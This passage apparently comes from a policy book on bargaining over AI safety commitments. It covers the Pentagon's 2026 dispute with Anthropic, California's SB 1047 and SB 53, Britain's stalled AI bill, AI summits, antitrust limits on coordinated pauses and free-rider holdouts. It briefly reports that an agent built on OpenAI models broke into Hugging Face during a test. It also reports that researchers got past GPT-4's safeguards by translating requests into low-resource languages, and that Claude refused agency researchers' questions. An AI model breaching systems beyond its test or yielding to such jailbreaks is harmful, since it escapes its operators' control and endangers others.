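The Trump administration also used pressure to loosen a developer's restrictions, in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude, the company's main AI model. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out facts that neither side disputed.

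American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these limits only by contract, and it couldn't see directly how the department used the model.

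That fall, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the department demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The department did not want a supplier to be able to veto lawful military operations. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts.

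On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct companies to supply goods and services for national defense, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

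The Pentagon's pressure was coercive linkage because it threatened Anthropic's other business. The company later estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of the July agreement. Threatening only to stop buying Claude would not have been coercive linkage, since a customer can refuse a product whose terms it dislikes, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered to help the department move to another supplier.

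The two threats also undermined each other. Judge Lin observed that the supply chain label implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while invoking the Defense Production Act would have implied that it was essential. A developer hearing both threats might reasonably have concluded that the Pentagon badly wanted its product and would hesitate to ban it.

### The designation and the rival contract

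Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Yet he also required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months while the department moved to another supplier, so carrying out the threat evidently hurt the Pentagon too.

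On 3 March the department made formal designations under Section 3252 of the military code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which lets agencies exclude suppliers that pose a risk. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, notes that the department chose the rarely used FASCSA over ordinary ways of winding down a contract.

A rival contract made losing Claude less of a problem for the Pentagon. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. A few days later it announced tighter wording on surveillance. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called the deal's reported protections "safety theater".

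If OpenAI described its contract correctly, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI similar to those it had rejected from Anthropic. The difference may have been who would interpret them. OpenAI's terms relied partly on existing law and policy, which the Pentagon applies itself, whereas Anthropic wanted its own prohibitions. A competitor of both companies would have learned that the Pentagon objected less to what the limits covered than to a supplier setting them.

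The pressure had effects before any court ruled. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company about the measures, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March because different courts review the two kinds of designation. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticizing them and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The law also gave Hegseth no power to order a general boycott.

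The department's own documents helped Anthropic's case. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, had written that the risk grew as Anthropic acted "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter future models regardless of its contract. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic couldn't have avoided the measures by accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February. If that was true, complying would have gained Anthropic little protection, which bears on whether the threat could have worked. But the lawyers made the argument months later, and Hegseth had presented the threat as one that Anthropic could avoid, so the concession is better evidence of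 how the government defended its actions than of what Anthropic believed at the time.

The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit considered only the FASCSA designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation during an active military conflict, and described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition of risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

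The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that the majority did not dispute Lin's reading of Section 3252. The majority held that FASCSA, unlike Section 3252, does not require a malicious motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought FASCSA did require one.

The courts also weighed the same incidents differently. According to Steptoe, the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms. Lin's order describes the first incident as a problem that Anthropic worked to fix in a commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The second incident began with an executive's remark to a contractor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company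 did not object to that use.

After both rulings, the department could keep Claude out of its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The FASCSA ruling did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Justice Department lawyers had already told Lin's court that contractors could use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The surviving restriction is much narrower than the boycott Hegseth announced. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat this restriction as binding, even though Lin's permanent injunction against the other measures still stands.

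The case was still open in late November. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

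On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If he described the terms accurately, the dispute had grown beyond the two restrictions in Lin's order.

The threat had neither made Anthropic give up those restrictions nor crippled the company, which had just sold shares to the public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. However, Lin's injunction had blocked the broadest measures since March. The Pentagon may still have gained if the threat made other suppliers more willing to accept its terms. Lin thought officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment. But OpenAI might have accepted "all lawful purposes"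 even if its rival had not been punished, so its contract is weak evidence that the punishment swayed other suppliers.

### What US law allows

American law limits this kind of pressure in several ways, and a safety regulator faces the same limits as the Pentagon.

**Unconstitutional conditions.** The government generally can't make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even if it could have refused the benefit entirely. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the requirement controlled what the groups said outside the program. The government may still decide what it is paying for. An agency could therefore buy only models that outside experts have tested, but it could not require a developer to publicly endorse the agency's AI policy as a condition of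 the sale.

**Permits.** A condition on a land-use permit needs a real connection to the project's effects. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), state officials would let a couple replace their beach house only if the public could walk across their land. The officials mainly worried that the new house would block the view of the ocean from the road, but a path along the beach would not restore that view. The Supreme Court called such a demand "an out-and-out plan of extortion". It later added that the burden must be roughly proportional to the project's effects, and that the rule also covers demands for money and permits refused because the applicant rejected the condition.

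A city could probably require a data center's developer to pay for the extra water and power capacity it needs. The city would have a much harder time showing that tests of an AI model are connected to the building permit. It is unclear whether the *Nollan* rule would apply, because the rule protects property and testing takes no land. A developer might argue, though, that forced access to its model takes trade secrets. Ordinary permitting law may be the more immediate obstacle, because officials usually have to decide on the grounds in the statute, and few building codes mention dangerous AI capabilities.

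**Retaliation for speech.** Officials may not punish a company for criticizing them. As Lin applied the rule, a company must show that its speech was protected, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government can answer that it would have done the same anyway. It has more freedom when it acts as a customer, but Lin held that a government-wide ban and a boycott by private contractors went well beyond choosing a supplier.

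The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims against the FASCSA designation, so it is less clear how far the rule protects a company when officials resent its criticism but also have a plausible security reason to exclude it. A safety regulator can reduce the risk of losing such a case by recording its technical reasons before threatening the developer, and by keeping complaints about the developer's press interviews out of the file.

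### Extortion or an ordinary condition

Some people object that any such pressure is extortion. Legislators give officials power over charities, land or purchasing for particular purposes, and an official who uses that power to get safety commitments is making policy that no legislature has approved. A developer with a pending application also has to concede more than a rival without one. And as the Anthropic dispute shows, the next official can use the same power to weaken safeguards.

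The usual reply is that approvals normally carry conditions. Builders pay for drains and roads, and merging companies sell divisions to protect competition. If officials could only approve or refuse, they would have to refuse some projects that would be acceptable with changes. The OpenAI restructuring gave the company a change it wanted while benefiting the public by keeping a nonprofit in formal control.

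Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a version of this reply for the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but says that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good argument for ending the contract, but it doesn't explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

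In *Economic Discrimination and Political Exchange* (1992), the political scientist Kenneth Oye distinguished extortion, in which a negotiator threatens to do something it would not otherwise want to do, from explanation, in which it warns of what it would do anyway. An attorney general who thinks a restructuring misuses charitable assets, for example, would object to it even if nobody had mentioned AI safety. Motives are hard to observe, so an outsider has to rely on other signs.

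| Sign | Attorneys general and OpenAI | Federal data-center sites | Pentagon and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer could lose by refusing | A restructuring that had to satisfy charity law | The chance to lease federal land | Business with all federal agencies and with defense contractors |
| How closely the condition fits the decision | Closely on control and mission, loosely on staying in California | Closely, since it covered models developed on the site | Closely for the Pentagon's own use, not at all for contractors' unrelated business |
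| Whether others faced the same terms | Charity law covers all nonprofits, but the terms were specific to OpenAI | Every applicant would have | All suppliers faced the "any lawful use" rule, but only Anthropic was banned |
| What would end the pressure | A statement of no objection | A signed lease | Unclear, given the government's later arguments |

No single sign is decisive. The OpenAI terms were specific to one company, but that alone doesn't make them suspicious, because few charities own a frontier developer. The promise to stay in California is more doubtful. It may help the state's attorney general supervise the nonprofit's assets, but it also protects local jobs and tax revenue, which is not the purpose of charity law.

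A safety regulator that wants to use a pending approval as leverage can apply the same check. If it would be unwilling to write the testing condition into the approval, with its legal basis and end date, it probably shouldn't raise the condition in a private meeting.

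## Deciding which issues to keep out

Every issue brought into the talks, whether offered in exchange or used as a threat, takes up time and may give someone else the power to block the deal. California and Britain both set out to regulate frontier developers by statute. California dropped its most contested terms and passed a law, while British ministers widened their plan and had introduced no bill by early December 2026. These outcomes seem to favor narrow agendas, although other things also changed in both places and narrow bills sometimes fail too.

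### How a wider scope weakens a deal

Adding an issue often adds someone who must consent to the deal. Suppose eight congressional committees must each approve a bill, as might have happened with the Great American AI Act, and each has a 90 percent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all eight approve it is only 43 percent. Party leaders can improve those odds by pressing every committee at once. A single committee for AI might improve them more, but the chairs who would lose power have reason to resist it. Lau and colleagues note that in November 2026 some incoming House committee leaders were reportedly lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

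A wider agenda delays agreement, which suits anyone content with the existing rules, so someone who wants no deal may support adding an issue. In 1956 the US House debated a bill to pay for school buildings, and Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from New York, proposed denying the money to segregated schools. Republicans who opposed all school aid helped pass his amendment, then joined southern Democrats to defeat the bill. Powell's aim was sincere, and political scientists disagree about whether the bill would have passed without the amendment. When someone proposes a worthy addition, a regulator can still ask whether its supporters would vote for the whole package.

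If investment is on the same agenda as safety testing, officials who expect to be judged on announcements have a reason to accept weaker testing. A testing program can take a year to produce results, and any accident it prevents goes unseen, while an investment makes news the same day. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, for example, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, though this doesn't mean France gave up safety promises to get the money.

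Officials' attention is also limited. Few of them can tell whether a technical definition covers the dangers it should, and those few can't check it while they are drafting copyright terms.

A short agenda doesn't guarantee careful drafting. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill with essentially one purpose, to let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems after a serious incident. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. But the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems offered to third parties, so it might not have applied to that breach, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

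### What a narrow scope leaves out

A regulator that discusses only testing has nothing to trade. It may also lose potential allies, because an agreement about catastrophic risk does little for someone rejected by a biased hiring system or a parent worried about a chatbot. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes British legislators as caught between preventing future catastrophe and dealing with present harm. Her examples of present harm include damage to mental health and a false intelligence report that could have led to military escalation.

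These people may have more political support than the safety campaigners. *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI*, a June 2026 Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, lists Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon among the states that had restricted how chatbots interact with people that year. The list includes both Republican-led and Democratic-led states. A frontier-model bill that ignored children might therefore lose votes.

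Legislators can keep those votes without putting everything in one bill. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, California's bill on frontier models, Governor Gavin Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks. Separate bills let each group pursue its own concern, but they also let a legislator vote for child protection and against model testing.

### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of advanced models to prepare safety plans and be able to turn off the models they controlled. The state attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

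Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the main duties | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model that took more than 10^26 operations |
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
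| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No general prohibition |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Largest penalties | A percentage of the model's computing cost | $1 million for each violation |

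SB 53 also dropped the duty on large computing providers to check their customers. It kept protection for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster, which interested universities and start-ups more than safety officials. So Wiener narrowed the scope, mainly by dropping the rules on audits, shutdown and computing providers, but he didn't limit it to safety. Much of the difference between the bills is in how strict the duties were on subjects that both covered.

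Several developers softened their position between SB 1047 and SB 53. Anthropic said in 2024 that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, without quite endorsing it, and then endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and before SB 53 passed, it asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules. Once SB 53 was law, both OpenAI and Meta responded favorably. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom for vetoing SB 1047 while calling efforts to promote AI safety "critical". Some business groups still objected to SB 53.

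Newsom's change of position mattered most. Newsom (2024) objected in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and that it was not based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

SB 53 doesn't resolve the first two complaints. It uses the same computing threshold, adds a revenue test that excludes smaller companies from the main duties, and applies regardless of where a model is deployed. Either those complaints weren't decisive, or they mattered less once the duties were lighter. A governor can more easily accept an imprecise threshold if crossing it requires a company to publish a document than if it makes the company liable for a disaster.

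Newsom's third complaint did get an answer. After the veto, he asked for a study of frontier models from a group of experts whose leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had criticized SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener rebuilt his bill around those ideas. The report also favored checks by outside parties, but Wiener removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before it passed, which suggests that expert support alone wasn't enough to keep every item in the bill.

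Narrowing SB 1047 had already failed once. Bustamante, in a note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, records that Wiener amended the bill in August 2024 on industry advice, removing a proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury. The state senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, but passed the amended version by only 30 to 9. Opposition probably grew because companies had begun to lobby harder, so the votes aren't evidence that the amendments backfired. But removing an agency and a criminal penalty wasn't enough to win over opponents while the liability remained.

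Congress may also have influenced Newsom. His veto message said a California-only approach might be justified, "especially absent federal action by Congress". A year later Congress had still not regulated frontier models, and the Senate had just voted down a ban on state AI laws.

Other states offer a partial check. Tam's *United States* describes Connecticut's frontier law as narrower than California's, with a focus on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Illinois instead added audits, and its bill still passed almost unanimously, so audits alone did not prevent passage, at least once developers were used to publishing safety plans elsewhere. In Utah, Doug Fiefia's bill resembled the California and New York laws but stalled after the White House sent legislators a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to it.

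The lighter duties probably explain why developers fought less hard. They explain less about Newsom's decision, because by 2025 he also had a report he had commissioned, and Congress had not acted. The stalled House bills that Saxena describes are another reason not to credit narrow scope alone.

### Britain's missing bill

Britain's plan was narrow at first. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wanted to make developers' voluntary testing promises binding and give the country's AI safety institute its own legal footing.

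The UK's AI bill was already delayed before ministers widened its scope. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (March 2025) links the delay to wider geopolitics and to Britain's refusal to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which brought it closer to the United States. In June, the *Guardian* reported that Kyle now planned to introduce a "comprehensive" bill covering both safety and copyright in the next session of Parliament.

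He had reasons to add copyright. Members of the House of Lords had repeatedly held up a separate data bill to demand that developers disclose which works they trained on, and a promise to deal with copyright later helped get that bill through. But the promise also tied the safety rules to an argument the government couldn't settle. The government's first proposal would have let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, and most of the creative industries rejected it. According to UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), ministers announced in March 2026 that the government "no longer has a preferred option".

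IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) describes an AI bill as "conspicuously absent" from the legislative program the government set out on 13 May 2026. In the autumn Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, used copyright as an argument against a bill. He claimed that current copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", Breese reports. John Buyers, a technology lawyer, told her that Narayan was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed works can lead to a civil lawsuit but is unlikely to be a crime. British copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. When the photo agency Getty sued the developer Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

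Widening the bill therefore seems to have contributed to its failure, though it probably wasn't the original cause. Ministers were already waiting for Washington in early 2025, and Britain has since changed its technology secretary and its prime minister. A narrow bill might have stalled too, but adding copyright made a stall more likely because ministers who wanted to legislate on safety now had to answer a harder question first.

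Some of the narrow plan may return through another bill. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that the government will consider how serious AI incidents and near misses could be reported under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In it, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". But the bill mainly protects essential services and doesn't require developers to admit testers.

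On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails he wants other countries to accept, including quick incident reporting and independent checks on developers. He plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He asked the companies for transparency and cooperation with the institute, but the release announced no AI bill.

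### From Seoul to New Delhi

The agenda of the international summits widened in a similar way. At Seoul in 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks and to stop work on any model they couldn't keep within set risk limits. Several still hadn't published theirs when the Paris summit opened. That summit added jobs, the environment, market concentration and public-interest AI to the agenda, and asked developers for nothing as demanding as the Seoul promise to stop work.

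In New Delhi in February 2026, frontier developers and Indian AI companies voluntarily promised to share anonymized, aggregated information about how people use AI, so that governments could plan for changes in jobs and skills. They also promised to improve tests of how well AI works in different languages and cultures. A company could keep both promises while releasing a model that breached the company's own risk limits, although its promises from Seoul would still apply.

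Supporters of the wider agenda don't regard it as a retreat. India organized its summit around "people, planet and progress", and argued that the agenda should reflect the concerns of those who will have to live with AI. Most countries have no frontier developer. Their governments have little say over the risk thresholds set in California, but their citizens may lose work to AI or depend on systems that handle their languages badly. Supporters argue that if a summit covers only extreme risks, most countries are being asked to endorse the worries of a few rich ones, and are unlikely to enforce the result.

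The language promise is also directly connected to safety. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu, for which AI developers have little training text. By trying several of these languages, they got past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, nearly 80 percent of the time. A developer that tests only in English could miss that weakness. This is what Haas calls a substantive linkage, and it is harder to claim one between safety and data on jobs.

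Widening the agenda attracted some governments but drove others away. The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris. Britain said the text didn't deal adequately with national security, while Vice President JD Vance criticized "excessive" regulation at the summit. More than eighty countries, including the United States and China, later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but its loose terms required little of them. The change of administration in Washington probably weakened the summits' safety demands at least as much as the longer agenda did. If Britain had hosted a narrow summit in 2025, it would still have had to persuade a US government that disliked new AI rules.

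### What rival developers may not settle together

Some issues must stay out because the parties can't lawfully agree on them. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit output without considering whether the agreement had benefits. For most other agreements, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harms.

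A promise to pause work on dangerous models could count as a limit on output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies the law to four versions of a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. In their scheme, when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others stop work on similar models until adequate precautions are in place.

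| How the pause comes about | Felstead's view of the legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract with one another | Considerable, because a court might condemn it as a limit on output |
| Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, and all pause when any model fails | Still some, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers' defense |
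| A law requires the pause | None for complying with it |

A negotiator who wants a coordinated pause should seek a statute, because an official who encourages rival developers to promise one another a pause may expose them to antitrust lawsuits. In a 1940 case against oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or approval of a price-fixing scheme gave no immunity without authority from Congress. Even if the Justice Department promises not to sue, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs still can. The Defense Production Act does offer companies a defense for some voluntary agreements that the president sponsors, if they follow its formal procedure.

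Developers may still lobby together for a law that would require them all to pause. They can also share some safety research. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Companies worry about how far such cooperation can legally go, and Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance. Felstead thinks the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter useful work. He also warns that a well-meant agreement to keep prices high enough to pay for safety research could be illegal.

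Competition law also serves safety here. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over an agreement with Daimler, which avoided a fine by reporting it. The three had the technology to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, but agreed not to compete by doing so. Frontier developers that draft a common standard among themselves could do something similar if they all understood its minimum to be the most any of them would do.

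### A rule borrowed from labor law

American labor law deals with a different problem, in which one side refuses to settle the main subject until it gets its way on another. In the early 1950s a division of the manufacturer Borg-Warner was bargaining with the United Auto Workers. The company refused to sign any contract without two clauses. One required all employees to vote on the company's last offer before any strike. The other named the local branch in the contract instead of the international union, which the government had certified as the workers' representative. The local gave in after a strike.

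In *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), the Supreme Court held that Borg-Warner had unlawfully refused to bargain, even though it had acted in good faith. Federal law requires employers and unions to bargain over wages, hours and other conditions of employment, and either side may hold out for its terms on those mandatory subjects. On other lawful subjects, either side may make proposals and the two may agree, but neither may refuse to sign a contract unless the other accepts such a proposal.

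Parties to AI talks could adopt a similar rule before they begin. They would list the subjects they must negotiate, such as testing, audits, security and incident reporting. Anyone could propose something else, but nobody could refuse a deal on the listed subjects because the others had rejected that proposal. A developer then couldn't refuse to agree to testing until it got a national rulebook, and California couldn't hold up a testing agreement to make a company keep its headquarters in the state.

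This rule would take away only the right to insist. It wouldn't force anyone to accept testing, just as labor law doesn't force either side to agree to a contract. A developer that finds testing too expensive could still refuse, and the regulator could then offer the rulebook in exchange.

Justice John Marshall Harlan, who dissented in part, doubted that anyone could bargain seriously over a proposal without being free to insist on it. He also saw that a party could hide its real demand by being stubborn about a mandatory subject. For example, a developer might object to every testing proposal while signaling that it would drop its objections in exchange for a rulebook. The National Labor Relations Board can investigate such conduct, but AI talks have no equivalent body. A neutral chair could help, or the parties could agree to publish their last offers on the listed subjects if the talks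 fail.

The parties would probably also fight over the list of issues they must discuss. In 1981 the US Supreme Court decided that an employer need not bargain over closing part of its business for economic reasons, although it must bargain over the effects on workers. A developer could similarly argue that it will discuss how to release a model safely but not whether to release it. Employers also have a legal duty to bargain, whereas a developer can usually leave voluntary talks whenever it likes, so a rule requiring it to discuss certain issues will hold only while it wants something from the talks.

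### Choosing what to exclude

An issue is a good candidate for exclusion if settling it requires consent from someone outside the talks, the safety commitment works without it, and its supporters can pursue it elsewhere. In talks about testing, copyright meets these conditions fairly well. Negotiators can't change copyright law themselves, testers can look for dangerous capabilities regardless of who gets paid for the training data, and rights holders can sue or lobby. Whistleblower protection is a poor candidate because a promise to test is less reliable if employees can't safely report that a company hid a failed test.

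Before leaving an issue out, the regulator should ask whether the developer would sign without it and whether anyone outside the negotiations could block the deal over its absence. British ministers could leave copyright out of their data bill, but peers had the votes to delay the bill.

If an excluded issue isn't addressed elsewhere, its supporters may try to force it back onto the agenda. Britain's handling of copyright in 2026 shows how a government can move an issue into separate processes. Parliament had required ministers to publish a report, which they did in March. In the accompanying statement, they promised a consultation on digital copies of people's likenesses, a taskforce on labeling AI-generated content, a review of how creators can control the use of their work, and a working group for independent artists. Only the consultation and the taskforce's interim report had even an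 approximate date.

The arrangement suited rights holders better than it may seem, because existing law stayed in place and developers still needed licenses to train in Britain. Whoever benefits from the current rule can accept a long delay. The other side needs more than a working group, and a regulator can offer several things that cost the safety deal little:

- The agreement can state that it leaves everyone's legal claims on the parked issue unchanged, so that signing doesn't look like surrender.
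- One named official can be responsible for a proposal by a fixed date, with the issue's supporters helping to write the terms of the work.
- The parties can promise not to make the disputed practice worse in the meantime, or agree on a modest interim rule that applies if the date passes without a decision.

Negotiators could set copyright aside, for example, and developers might agree to publish a summary of their training sources if Parliament passes no rule within a year. Authors would then get something if the talks dragged on, and developers that didn't want to publish the summary would have a reason to return to the talks.

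## Dealing with developers that refuse to sign

Keeping a disputed issue such as copyright out of the talks removes one reason to refuse a deal, but some developers may refuse anyway. Meta has not signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI signed only one of its three chapters. A regulator that wants the remaining signatures needs to know why developers are withholding them, because making a concession to win over one holdout can encourage others to wait for concessions too.

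### Three reasons to refuse

Some holdouts want better terms and would sign some version of the deal. Others free-ride on their rivals' promises. Still others object on principle, for example because they think officials should not judge unreleased models, and they might refuse even if signing put no burden on them.

A developer's public statement is weak evidence of why it refused to sign, since few companies will admit to free-riding. Its conduct is better evidence, especially how it responds when the terms change.

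| Holdout | Likely conduct | What might bring it in |
|---|---|---|
| Wants better terms | Proposes specific amendments and keeps talking | The amendment, or a deadline it believes |
| Free-rides | Praises the agreement, asks for little and delays | A benefit only for signatories, or a rule that the deal fails without it |
| Objects on principle | Gives the same reasons after the terms improve, and accepts losses for refusing | Another way to reach the same safety result; otherwise a statute |

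Comparing a developer's responses to several agreements also helps explain why it refused one. Google signed the EU code and the White House accord but was absent from the Paris call of November 2026, so a general objection to safety commitments can't explain its absence. A position that a developer keeps despite losses is stronger evidence of its motives. Anthropic kept two restrictions on military use after the government had banned its products, which is hard to explain as bargaining alone.

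A developer may sincerely dislike one clause and also welcome the delay that arguing about it causes. The regulator can test this by offering to remove the clause if the developer signs by a set date. It should offer the same change to developers that have already signed, so that it doesn't reward refusal.

### Five developers and a shared benefit

Suppose five developers are asked to accept outside testing. The points used here are invented and separate from those in the earlier example. Each developer that signs loses 4 points, but each signature gives every developer 1.5 points, because fewer accidents mean more public trust in AI. If all five sign, each gains 7.5 points and loses 4, for a net gain of 3.5. A developer that refuses while the other four sign gains 6 points and loses nothing.

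| Developers that sign | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 5 | 3.5 | – | 17.5 |

Signing makes a developer 2.5 points worse off whatever the others do, because it gives up 4 points and gets back only 1.5 of the benefit it creates. If each developer considers only its own interest, none of them signs, and each of the five misses the 3.5 points it would have gained if all had signed.

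With a signatory benefit of 2.5, a developer does equally well by signing or refusing, and anything slightly larger makes signing better. The government must be able to withhold the benefit from developers that refuse to sign. If the benefit comes out of the government's own payoff, it loses 12.5 points for five signatures, but it gives up much less with some benefits. A shorter inspection, for example, may even save the government work.

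The regulator could instead write the agreement so that it binds nobody until all five have signed. Refusing then earns 0 instead of 6, while signing earns 3.5, so no developer gains by free riding. But each developer now has a veto, which it can use to hold out for better terms. Suppose one of them demands to be let off half the testing, which halves both the cost and the benefit of its signature. It would get 4.75, and the other four would get 2.75 each. They would probably give in, since they would get 0 without a deal.

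A veto does even more harm when one developer objects to signing on principle. If that developer counts signing as a loss of 9 points, it would end up 1.5 points worse off even in a complete agreement, so it refuses. The other four then get nothing, although they could have gained 2 points each by going ahead without it.

A threshold of three is a compromise. Once three developers sign, the deal takes effect, and each signatory gets 0.5 while each of the two outsiders gets 4.5. None of the three wants to leave, because the deal would lapse and it would get 0. Neither outsider wants to join, because a fourth signatory would get only 2. But all five would rather be outsiders, so each may delay signing in the hope that others will sign first. A regulator can sometimes prevent that by first approaching the developers with the lowest costs, such as those that already pay for outside testing.

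### Barrett and the Montreal Protocol

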